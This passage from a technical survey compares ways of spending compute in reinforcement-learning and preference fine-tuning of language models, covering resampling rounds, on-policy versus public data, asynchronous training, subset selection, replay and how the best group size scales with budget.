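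The counting experiment covers only one synthetic task and one model, with three random seeds per setting, and it trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA). Chaudhry added the three-round run and the comparisons on easy and mixed prompts after seeing the first test results. GRPO training on the curated prompts also took 25.1 GPU-hours, while three-round RFT took 8.0, excluding the shared draw behind its first round. With equal GPU time, RFT could probably have run several more rounds.

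### Why later rounds add less

Pang and colleagues resampled for up to four rounds on three tasks. The gains fell over the rounds in the same way on all three, though the model is now old and its accuracy levels are of historical interest.

| Round | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% (+17.5) | 17.7% (+5.2) | 84.8% (+7.0) |
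| 2 | 78.0% (+4.9) | 19.9% (+2.2) | 86.2% (+1.4) |
| 3 | 81.1% (+3.1) | 20.8% (+0.9) | 86.7% (+0.5) |
| 4 | 81.6% (+0.5) | not run | not run |

On the grade-school problems, each round drew 30 candidates for each of about 7,500 problems, or roughly 225,000 in total. The first round raised accuracy by 17.5 points and the last by half a point. Gains inevitably shrink somewhat as accuracy approaches 100%, but the share of remaining errors that each round removed also fell, from 39% in the first round to 18%, 14% and 3% in the next three.

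Every round used the same prompts, so fewer of them yielded pairs as the policy answered more of them correctly. For the science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. In later rounds, the team raised the sampling temperature to make the policy's outputs more random and produce more wrong answers.

A shortage of pairs can't fully explain the falling gains, because they also fell in competition mathematics, where every round had about 75,000 pairs. The policy may have already learned most of what it could from those problems. Its candidates may also have become more alike. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the variety of the policy's next-token choices fell sharply during online and semi-online mathematics training. New prompts would directly address a shortage of pairs or a lack of new material to learn from, while drawing more candidates for the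 old prompts mostly repeats work.

Pang and colleagues tested whether the second round helped because of fresh candidates or extra training. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. This favors resampling, but the comparison matched only the amount of training. The doubled set apparently came from the same 30 candidates per problem, while two rounds used 60. Drawing all 60 candidates in the single round would have been a better control.

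Returns fell more slowly in the length-regularized DPO experiment described earlier. Liu and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 17.7% at the start and 29.4%, 42.1% and 50.5% after the three rounds, so the gains were 11.7, 12.7 and 8.4 points. The first round used existing answers, and the second was the first to use fresh candidates. More epochs on the first round's pairs brought no significant gain. But accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 73.7% to 66.4% in the second round, and a team tracking only the win rate would have missed this reason to stop.

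### When another model's answers work better

The policy limits the quality of on-policy candidates. If a weak model writes five poor answers, the best of them is still poor, and a preference pair built from them may improve the model less than one from a public dataset, which needs no sampling.

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either answers from the model being trained or public answers written by a variety of other models. The same preference model labeled both kinds. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

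| Data used | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Public | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Public, then public | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Public, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then public | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which had already been through preference training, did best when trained on its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only learned to imitate example conversations, did far better with a round of public answers followed by a round of its own than with two rounds of its own. That sequence also needed half the sampling. Phi-2 got worse in the first round when trained on its own answers.

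Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into an early stage, when the policy needs varied answers to learn what the preference model rewards, and a later stage, when it needs good answers. To test this, they trained Zephyr on answers written by Llama 3, which were better than the public ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama 3's answers added 5.4 points and the public answers added 12.7. After a round on public answers, Llama 3's answers added 8.6 points and more public answers added 3.0. Zephyr's own answers added 12.5 points at that stage, so being on-policy had some value beyond answer quality.

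*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, provides evidence for using on-policy data. DPO on a 9-billion-parameter model's own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. When the answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. The study attributes the difference to the source of the answers, not their quality, but quality is hard to rule out because the second model was a third of the size.

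Sun and colleagues propose a test that a team can run before paying for a full round. For each of a sample of prompts, take two answers from the policy and two from the existing dataset, and have the preference model compare each of the policy's answers with each of the others. If the policy's answers win more than half of the comparisons, train on them, and otherwise use the existing data. Before training, they won 62% for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which correctly predicts the better choice in all three cases. (The paper's formula for this score has the two counts reversed, but its interpretation of the results is clear.)

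The test failed once on these models. Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons after a round of training on its own answers, but training on public answers then improved it more (8.5 points versus 5.5). The preference model can also rank answers wrongly or favor longer ones. But the test takes little compute. With 250 prompts, it needs 500 new answers and 1,000 comparisons, and the estimated share of wins should be within about six points of the true share.

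## Where should spare generation or training capacity go?

When separate GPUs handle generation and training, one group can generate the next batch of candidates while the other updates the policy on the previous batch. Each batch then comes from a policy that is one update old, and a step takes as long as the slower stage. The timeline shows two cases in which one stage needs 20 seconds per batch and the other needs 40.

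| Seconds | Training slower: generating GPUs | Training slower: training GPUs | Generation slower: generating GPUs | Generation slower: training GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | write batch 2 | train on batch 1 | write batch 2 | train on batch 1 |
| 20–40 | idle | train on batch 1 | write batch 2 | idle |
| 40–60 | write batch 3 | train on batch 2 | write batch 3 | train on batch 2 |
| 60–80 | idle | train on batch 2 | write batch 3 | idle |

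Running the stages in turn would take 60 seconds per batch in either case. Overlapping them cuts that to 40 but leaves one group of GPUs idle half the time. When training is slower, the idle GPUs could generate twice as many candidates per prompt without delaying the next update. When generation is slower, they could train on each batch twice. The learner in the Olmo 3 run described earlier waited 75% of the time, which was enough for three extra passes over each batch.

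A team can also move GPUs from the idle side to the busy one, and should usually try that first, but it isn't always possible. On a four-GPU machine with one GPU generating, generation has no GPU to spare, and training must keep enough GPUs to hold the policy, its gradients and the optimizer state in memory.

### Overlap and stale data

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested overlapping generation with training, and both uses of idle time, on preference tasks. Its largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot with online DPO, using one H100 for generation and seven for training. Judged by GPT-4o, the chatbot won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, with or without overlap, up from 31.8% before training.

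The size of the time saving is less clear. The headline figures are 230 minutes without overlap and 142 with it, or 38% less. Another table in the same paper gives 213 and 154 minutes, or 28% less, and the step timings support this lower figure. Generation took 21 seconds and training 33 when they alternated. Perfect overlap would have cut each step from 54 seconds to 33, but the overlapped steps took 39 because the two processes slowed each other down.

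Overlapping generation and training can at most halve the run time, and it comes closest to that when the two stages take equally long. In a grade-school mathematics run with a 1-billion-parameter model, generation took 12.2 seconds and training took 12.8. Overlap shortened that run from 218 minutes to 129, and accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 52.2% without overlap.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how much staleness different methods tolerate by training small models to summarize Reddit posts. They generated between 1 and 64 mini-batches at a time, then made one update on each. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people to label the preference data for the smaller reward model used in training, and to judge the final summaries against human-written ones.

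PPO did best on fresh data but lost much of its advantage as the data became staler, although generating two mini-batches at a time was about as good as generating one. Online DPO tolerated stale data best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well with 64 mini-batches. Best-of-2 fine-tuning, which samples two answers and imitates the better one, did not tolerate it well. Online DPO also samples two answers, so the second answer alone can't explain its tolerance. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the explanation is the contrast between the answers in its loss. Larger policies also tolerated stale data better, but larger reward models did not improve tolerance. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the run with 64 mini-batches finished close to the best result.

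### More candidates when training is slower

In the 2.8-billion-parameter summarization run, three GPUs took twice as long to train on a batch as one GPU took to generate it. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the generating GPU's idle time to sample four candidates per prompt instead of two, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring. This roughly doubled the average reward gap within a pair, close to the factor of 1.8 that normally distributed scores would give. Learning sped up so much that the team halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. The policy reached the same win rate about 2.5 times faster than in the synchronous run, but at a higher KL divergence from the starting model.

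Only part of that speed-up comes from the extra candidates. The overlapped run with two candidates was already 25% faster than the synchronous run, which also used much slower generation software. Halving the number of updates accounts for the remaining factor of two.

This saving doesn't depend on having idle GPUs. Sampling four candidates per prompt instead of two, for half as many prompts, keeps the total number of candidates the same but halves the number of training pairs. By the earlier formula for DPO with a reward model the size of the policy, this cuts total arithmetic by a third. The change therefore looks worthwhile if the extra drift is acceptable. Four candidates is also far below the pool sizes at which extreme pairs caused problems.

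### Training on a chosen subset

Under GRPO, sampling more candidates also makes each update take longer. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) introduces PODS (policy optimization with down-sampling) to avoid this. PODS samples and scores N candidates per prompt but updates on only m of them, choosing the subset whose rewards have the greatest variance.

Suppose eight candidates score 1, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and m is four.

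| Candidates kept | Scores | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 highest | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 0.25 |
| 1 lowest, 3 highest | 1, 7, 8, 8 | 8.50 |
| 2 lowest, 2 highest | 1, 5, 8, 8 | 8.25 |
| 3 lowest, 1 highest | 1, 5, 6, 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 lowest | 1, 5, 6, 6 | 4.25 |

PODS keeps the candidates that scored 1, 7, 8 and 8. It then calculates the GRPO weights from only those four, giving about −1.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. With right-or-wrong rewards and an even m, the rule keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers whenever there are enough of each.

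The table needs only five rows, although there are 70 ways to choose four candidates from eight, because the highest-variance subset always comes from the two ends of the ranking. If a subset includes a score below its mean but leaves out an even lower one, swapping in the lower score moves that member further from the mean. The mean also falls, but too little to cancel the gain, so the variance can't decrease. The same argument applies to scores above the mean. Repeating such swaps leads to a subset of the k lowest scores and the m − k highest, for some k from 0 to m. The software can sort the rewards and check these m + 1 subsets in almost no time.

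In six settings with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, PODS reached 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times faster. All six used mathematics or chemistry questions with checkable answers. The comparisons fall into two groups:

- On a single GPU, PODS sampled two to eight times as many candidates per prompt as ordinary GRPO, and was 1.8 to 3.0 times faster. The largest speed-up came from a setting in which it also trained on twice as many candidates.
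- On eight GPUs, both methods sampled 512 candidates per prompt, but PODS trained on 128 and GRPO on all of them. PODS was 1.7 times faster.

The eight-GPU results compare PODS with a wasteful baseline, since accuracy improves little beyond 8 or 16 candidates in most experiments. A comparison with GRPO at 128 candidates or fewer would have been more useful. The single-GPU results are better evidence for using spare generation capacity to sample more candidates to choose from. In one of those settings, the best pool size was about 64, and results worsened beyond 128 as generation slowed. The greatest-variance rule also beat both random selection and keeping only the highest-scoring candidates. Xu and colleagues recommend training on a quarter to a half of the pool, and note that using more prompts with fewer candidates each might bring similar gains.

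PODS doesn't reduce generation time, because it selects from candidates the system has already written. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put generation at 50% to 80% of each step in large-scale training. If updates took the rest of the step and PODS cut them to a quarter of their length, a synchronous step would be 38% shorter with generation at 50% and 15% shorter with generation at 80%. If the stages overlap and generation is slower, PODS saves no time, because the training GPUs just wait longer. Speeding up generation would help more in that case. Hu and colleagues' system lets long answers finish under the policy version that started them while other GPUs begin new answers with the latest version. It raised throughput by up to 2.12 times over synchronous training.

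In tool calling, by contrast, updates took three to five times as long as generation. Training on a quarter of the candidates would make each step 2.3 to 2.7 times faster. Liu and colleagues combined the PODS rule with skipping prompts that the policy had recently solved on every attempt, and reached comparable performance 1.7 times faster for single-turn tasks and 2.6 times faster for multi-turn ones. They didn't separate the effects of the two methods.

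### More updates when generation is slower

If the training GPUs are idle, they can make several updates on each batch. In summarization experiments, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared one, two and three updates per mini-batch. With 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter policies, more updates gave a higher win rate for the same number of samples, but the researchers report no such gain at 2.8 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the extra updates increased the KL divergence needed to reach a given win rate.

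The loss function strongly affects how many updates are safe. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested DG, a method that doesn't limit how far an update can move the policy. On a small task of copying a sequence in reverse, DG's final error was 2.0% with one pass per batch and 48.3% with four. PPO and GRPO, which do limit how far the policy moves, were much more stable with four passes.

Those limits can still fail in longer runs. *When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared using samples once with updating on them repeatedly, for GRPO on mathematics, web shopping, household tasks and search. Models trained with repeated updates learned faster at first, but their accuracy then collapsed.

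The collapse has to do with how GRPO corrects for stale data. It multiplies a token's gradient by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. A token that has become twice as likely counts double, because it would appear twice as often in fresh data. To prevent large jumps, GRPO stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. But this clipping doesn't limit high ratios in answers that scored below average. If other updates raise a token's probability in such an answer from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, and a few such tokens can dominate the gradient.

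Miao and colleagues found that the collapse coincided with a sudden change in the model's last layer, which converts its internal state into token probabilities. Their method monitors the size of that layer's gradient and, when it jumps abnormally, discards the update and moves on to a new batch. It matched or beat using each batch once, with up to 2.93 times the sample efficiency and up to 2.14 times the speed. The speed-up is smaller because the additional updates take time.

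### Keeping old candidates

Idle training GPUs can also train on candidates from earlier batches, which is called experience replay. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) studies this for PPO in simulated environments rather than language models. Using samples from the last four iterations gave most of the benefit, though the best number of iterations to reuse varied by environment. Making the same number of updates on only the newest samples didn't produce the same gain, so the older samples themselves contributed to it.

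Language models change quickly with each update, so replay methods usually favor recent candidates. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, keep every fresh candidate in the batch, add old ones whose rewards were far from their group's average, and delete any beyond an age limit. On five mathematics benchmarks, this beat both GRPO and simple replay at three model sizes. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) trains on fresh candidates and uses old ones only to estimate a prompt's average reward. This method performed about as well as the best setting without replay on two mathematics datasets.

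The evidence for replay on preference tasks is weaker. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) store candidates from many generating GPUs and choose which to train on by reward or recency. They report speed-ups of four times or more across mathematics, preference tuning and automated red-teaming (searching for prompts that make a model misbehave), with online DPO among the baselines. Their method also uses a different loss, so replay alone may not explain the gain.

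Replaying old candidates can fill idle time on the training GPUs, but once that time is used up, each replayed candidate takes the place of a fresh one. *ReFlow* (2026) points out that a larger share of old candidates reduces the need for generation and shifts the bottleneck to the training GPUs.

### Better corrections for stale data

A team can generate more candidates at once if its loss handles stale data well. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, generated all the candidates for a run in four stages, with 1,024 updates after each. Standard GRPO, as they ran it, would refresh its candidates 1,024 times over the same 4,096 updates.

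With the usual clipping range, more and more tokens stopped contributing and accuracy leveled off early. With a looser range of 0 to 5, accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to below-average answers containing a token that the current policy was very unlikely to produce. The policy would hardly ever reach the text after that token, but GRPO kept training on it. Dropping those answers stabilized the run. Average accuracy matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models, and training was 1.53 times faster on average. Much of the speedup comes from switching less often between generation and training on shared GPUs, so it should be smaller for teams that run the two on separate hardware.

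Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid ratios as weights altogether. For each candidate y to a prompt x, their loss is

( β log( π(y | x) / π_s(y | x) ) − (r − V) )²

Here π_s is the policy that wrote the candidate, r is its reward, and V is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β) over the prompt's candidates. Suppose two of eight candidates are right and β is 1. Then V is 0.36, and the loss is smallest when each right answer is 1.9 times as probable as it was when sampled and each wrong one is 0.7 times as probable. Unlike GRPO's loss, this one gives the policy target probabilities, and once the policy reaches them, further passes over the same candidates stop changing it.

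On programming problems, Ritter and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 candidates drawn in two rounds, with four passes over the second round. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model that started from the same base and was trained with GRPO on about 650,000 candidates. The comparison slightly favors their model, because they report whichever of four checkpoints scored best on the test problems.

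Lower numerical precision also speeds up generation, but it makes even fresh candidates slightly off-policy. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry et al., 2026) adjusts for the mismatch using each batch's effective sample size, which is the squared average of the token ratios divided by the average of their squares. It equals 1 when all ratios are the same, and falls to 0.31 if nine tokens have a ratio of 1 and a tenth has a ratio of 11. When it is lower, the method caps each token's weight more tightly and increases the penalty for moving away from the sampling policy.

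With 8-bit generation and an 8-billion-parameter model, the new method and GRPO peaked at almost the same training reward (0.550 and 0.542). GRPO then fell below 0.1 within eleven updates, while the new method stayed above 0.49 through update 35. In other tests, both methods collapsed at a low sampling temperature, and GRPO with a well-chosen clipping range sometimes matched or beat the new method. Each result comes from a single run.

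### Is higher KL a loss of quality?

In Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarization experiments, using idle capacity for extra candidates or repeated updates left the model further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, at the same win rate. By contrast, PPO runs on stale data followed the same curve of win rate against KL as runs on fresh data, but moved along it more slowly.

The gold reward model, which the policy had not trained directly against, scored the summaries as highly as before. But the experiment didn't test whether the extra drift harmed the model's other abilities, and a win rate on summaries can't show this. Such harm could be large, since the earlier chat run lost about 12 points on Math500 while its win rates rose.

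Under the limit given earlier for normally distributed scores, raising the average by one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5. A policy that makes the same gain at a KL divergence of 1.0 has drifted twice as far as necessary. The KL figure doesn't show whether the excess drift is harmless changes in wording or lost knowledge. For extra candidates, the gap shrank as the policy grew but was still visible at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size in that experiment.

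A reliable checker leaves the policy fewer scoring errors to exploit, so there is less reason to keep it close to the starting model. Ritter et al. and Fakoor et al. used no penalty for drifting from that model, and neither did Xu et al. in five of their six settings. Reuse becomes unstable because of the distance between the current policy and the policy that wrote the candidates. That distance returns to nearly zero at each refresh, while drift from the starting model can keep growing.

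A team can check whether the drift matters for its model by comparing a fast run and a slow run at the same win rate, using tests of abilities that neither run trained. If the fast run scores lower, it saved time but lost some quality. If the two score equally well, the fast run's higher KL is a weak reason to choose the slow one.

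## How does the best split change as the budget grows?

The best number of candidates for a small run can be too low for a large one. Most experiments have compared settings at only one or two budgets, which isn't enough to show how the choice should change. Cheng and colleagues measured how it changes for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours. Their budget, introduced earlier, is C = P × N × M, where P is the number of prompts per batch and M is the number of updates.

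The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of math problems. The easy set has 6,000 problems that the model initially solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and the hard set has 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. The team varied P from 32 to 1,024 and N from 8 to 2,048, with batches capped at 65,536 candidates on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set. The team also tested a 4B Qwen3 model and an 8B Llama 3.1 model.

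The team had to adjust training to keep it stable across such different batch sizes. It raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. On easy problems, it also penalized drift and loss of variety in the answers, but it left those penalties out on hard problems because they made training unstable. The easy and hard sets therefore differ in training recipe as well as difficulty.

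To find the best N for each budget, Cheng and colleagues kept only the checkpoints that set a new accuracy record on 300 held-out problems. They fitted a smooth rising curve of accuracy against budget for each N, then took the N with the highest curve at a given budget as the best. Each accuracy figure averages 1,200 answers, so its standard error is up to about 1.4 points. Fitting curves smooths out some of that noise, but keeping only the records favors checkpoints that scored high by chance.

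### A rising optimum with a ceiling

With 32 prompts per batch, small groups of candidates improved accuracy quickly and then leveled off. Larger groups started more slowly but kept improving for longer, so the best group size, N, rose with the budget. On logarithmic scales, the best N followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. On the easy set it flattened at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. Measuring the budget in generated tokens instead of candidates gave almost the same curve, with a gentler slope because answers grew longer in the best large runs.

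On the hard set, the best N flattened at a lower value, and 512 candidates gave worse final accuracy. Large groups use many candidates on problems that remain unsolved, which leaves less of the budget for updates on problems the policy already solves occasionally. The batch cap doesn't explain this result, because it allowed 512 candidates for each of 32 prompts. At 1,024 prompts per batch, however, the cap on the hard set allows only 16 candidates per prompt, so an apparent optimum of 16 there is weak evidence that 16 is best.

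On easy problems, varying the number of prompts per batch changed accuracy by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for varying N. On hard problems, the effects were similar, at 2.2% and 3.1%, and neither was far above the noise. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing N from the fitted curve, using the fewest prompts per batch that train stably, and spending the rest of the budget on updates.

When hardware fixes the total batch size, sampling more candidates per prompt (N) means using fewer prompts (P). With 8,192 candidates per batch on the easy set, the best N rose and the best P fell as the number of updates grew. On the hard set, the best N did not move steadily in one direction. At intermediate numbers of updates, adding prompts sometimes helped more than adding candidates, probably because the extra prompts kept the policy from overfitting to the few problems it had begun to solve.

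The ceiling also depends on the data and the model. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best N stopped rising at 256, and a run with 512 candidates overfitted. For the Qwen3 and Llama models, accuracy on held-out easy problems leveled off or fell at N = 128. The evidence that the best N rises with the budget is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ceiling, and 512 is a poor default for another model.

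Smaller studies are consistent with the low-budget end of these curves. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports grade-school mathematics accuracy of 52.8% with 8 candidates, 54.2% with 16, 54.8% with 32 and 55.3% with 128. The whole gain is within the noise of a single run, and the run with 128 candidates took 44.5 GPU-hours. *SALT* (2026) varied N from 2 to 256 at a fixed budget of candidates and also found diminishing returns for GRPO. It attributes them to cancellation, in which the updates from different candidates increasingly offset one another.

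### What the extra candidates do

A larger group gives GRPO a more precise average reward to compare each candidate with, but this can't explain an optimum in the hundreds. By the earlier estimate, eight candidates provide 88% of the information per candidate that a perfectly known average would give. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by comparing three settings: training on 256 candidates per prompt, training on 64, and training on a random 64 of 256 with the average calculated from all 256. The third did no better than the second, so the benefit of the larger group came from training on more candidates.

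On easy problems, those candidates mainly make success more reliable. Cheng and colleagues drew four answers to each held-out problem and measured how often all four were right and how often at least one was. On the easy set, getting all four right most often took a larger N than getting at least one right most often. On the hard set, getting at least one right took the larger N, because large groups helped the policy find rare successes. For problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, larger groups kept raising the chance of at least one right answer, but the share of problems with four right answers peaked at N = 64.

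A simple calculation predicts that large groups should be a mistake. Suppose there is only one problem, and the policy chooses among a fixed list of answers whose probabilities it can adjust separately. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines. After M updates with N candidates each, the gap between the policy and the best possible one is at most of the order of

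a/(N × M) + b/M

The first term comes from noise in the updates and the second from the limited number of steps, and b is much smaller than a. If N × M is fixed at T, the bound becomes (a + bN)/T, which is smallest when N is as small as possible. If a = 100b, increasing N from 8 to 512 candidates makes the bound 5.7 times as large.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap between this prediction and their results to interference. A real policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that helps with one can undo progress on another. All the easy problems started with success rates of 30% to 60%. After training with N = 8, the success rates on many of them were near 100%, but those on a noticeable share had fallen close to zero. With N = 128 and the same budget, success rates were more even. On the hard set, larger groups left fewer problems unsolved, while small groups made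 the policy more reliable on a subset of problems.

Small groups might also do badly because the policy overfits to problems it sees too often. A budget of ten million candidates allows about 1,670 for each of the 6,000 easy problems, so the policy returns to each problem about 208 times at N = 8 but only about three times at N = 512. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. With only 500 problems, each one comes up 12 times as often, which should favor larger groups even more, but the best N fell. The uneven success rates fit interference well, though they don't prove it.

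*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives a different rule, in which the best group size for GRPO depends on the training data and the model's architecture but not on the budget or the number of updates. This could agree with Cheng and colleagues' results at large budgets, where the best N has stopped rising, but it conflicts with the rise at smaller budgets.

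### Separating the ceiling from the speed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide a way to describe why a method that leads early can lose later. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They fitted each run's accuracy R on held-out problems with

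R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is now compute in GPU-hours, and R_0 is the starting accuracy. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises. The table gives fitted values for variants of ScaleRL, the training recipe the study recommends. The standard version used 16 candidates per prompt, 768 per update and a generation limit of about 14,000 tokens.

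| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| N = 8, same batch size | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| N = 24, same batch size | 0.590 | 2.22 | 3,054 |
| N = 32, same batch size | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |
| 512 candidates per update | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 candidates per update | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |

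Khatri and colleagues estimate the margin of error for the ceiling at 0.02, based on three repeats of the standard run. The ceiling shows no clear trend with the number of candidates per prompt, but the largest batch raised it by 0.035. They once describe that batch as 2,048 prompts, but the sizes listed beside it count candidates. According to the fits, the standard run makes 70% of its eventual gain in the first 4,000 GPU-hours, while the run with the largest batch makes only 15%. For a starting accuracy between 20% and 40%, the two curves cross at roughly 30,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Someone who compared the runs only up to 4,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the wrong batch size for a long run.

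The fits also predicted later results well. In a 100,000 GPU-hour run, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half and gave an accuracy ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same half predicted that accuracy would eventually reach 100%.

Both studies found that the best setting changes with the budget, but they seem to disagree about N. With batch size fixed, Khatri and colleagues found that N had almost no effect, while Cheng and colleagues found a clear effect on easy problems. However, they tested different ranges. Khatri and colleagues varied N only from 8 to 32 with 768 candidates per update, and they suggest that differences might appear in batches above about 2,000. Cheng and colleagues' fixed-batch tests started at 4,096. For a run with batches of a few hundred candidates, the choice of N between 8 and 32 probably matters little, and a larger budget may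 be better used for larger batches.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, help explain why large batches become worthwhile late. They measure how closely an update points in the direction that would raise the average reward fastest. For a batch of B candidates, this alignment is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

The noise scale ν measures how much individual candidates' gradients vary compared with their average, and c is the best alignment possible with an unlimited batch. A batch of size ν reaches 71% of c, a batch of 4ν reaches 89%, and a batch of 16ν reaches 97%. The average gradient usually shrinks during training, which raises ν and makes a larger batch useful.

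This account also applies to the choice of method. PPO uses a critic, a network that predicts reward, which makes updates less noisy but can bias their direction. Across more than 1,200 runs, PPO generally outperformed GRPO with small batches. In mathematics, GRPO caught up or overtook it at batches of 256 to about 1,000 candidates, depending on how much PPO relied on the critic. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO caught up only at about 2,000. Wei and colleagues conclude that a critic is worth its compute on a small budget, but less so on a large one. They also found that 16 candidates per prompt is at or near the best group size for GRPO in a batch of 4,096. They measured the direction of an update, not the outcome of a whole run, so this finding doesn't contradict an optimum in the hundreds.

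*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* estimates that reinforcement learning should take about 20% of total training compute for a 50-million-parameter model and about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

### Widening the search after progress stalls

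If small groups learn quickly and then level off, a team could start with a small N and raise it later. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested raising N on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps at N = 16. Training then continued with either 16 or 512 candidates per prompt.

| Run | Prompts per step | Candidates drawn | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
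|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| N = 16 | 512 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| N = 512 | 128 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| N = 512 | 128 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

For about the same number of candidates, the larger groups raised scores by 0.6 points in mathematics and code and by 1.3 points on the puzzles. They also took 27% less time. Generation ran twice as fast because the GPUs worked on more answers at once and reused more of the prompt processing. After about 140 hours, the advantage averaged only 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 problem instances, though it was statistically significant.

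The experiment can't show that N itself caused the improvement. The N = 512 run used 65,536 candidates per step after dropping prompts with all right or all wrong answers, while the N = 16 run used 8,192. The N = 512 run also had a learning rate 2.8 times as high. Since Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by enlarging the batch without changing N, a run with 16 candidates for each of 4,096 prompts would have been a better control. Liu and colleagues didn't test any value between 16 and 512, or use 512 from the beginning of a run. The results support changing the recipe after a plateau, but not a particular schedule for N.

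Their theory concerns right answers that the policy happens not to sample. Raising the probability of some answers lowers the probability of others, so a right answer missing from the group can become less likely. For an answer with probability p, the expected size of the term that can cause this harm is proportional to

p² × (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.01, going from 16 candidates to 512 cuts this from 85% of its maximum to less than 1%, but at p = 0.0001 it is still at 95% with 512 candidates. The theory and simulation treat each answer as a single choice from a vocabulary. A full solution of several thousand tokens usually has a far smaller probability than either of these values, so even 512 candidates leave nearly all possible solutions unsampled.

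### Transfer to preference training

Unlike GRPO, DPO with one pair per prompt uses extra candidates only to select that pair. By the earlier formula, going from 8 candidates to 512 takes 43 times as much arithmetic per prompt, but the expected gap between the best and worst scores only about doubles. The larger gap may not help, since pairs with an extreme rejected answer lowered win rates in the experiments described earlier. An optimum of 512 candidates for GRPO is therefore no reason to sample 512 for DPO. Extra DPO compute is more likely to help if it goes to new prompts or further rounds.

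Reward-model scores also remove one of the two benefits of large groups, because they provide a signal even when every answer to a problem is poor. Large groups might still make good answers more reliable, but Hou and colleagues saw gains slow between 8 and 16 candidates when using a reward model.

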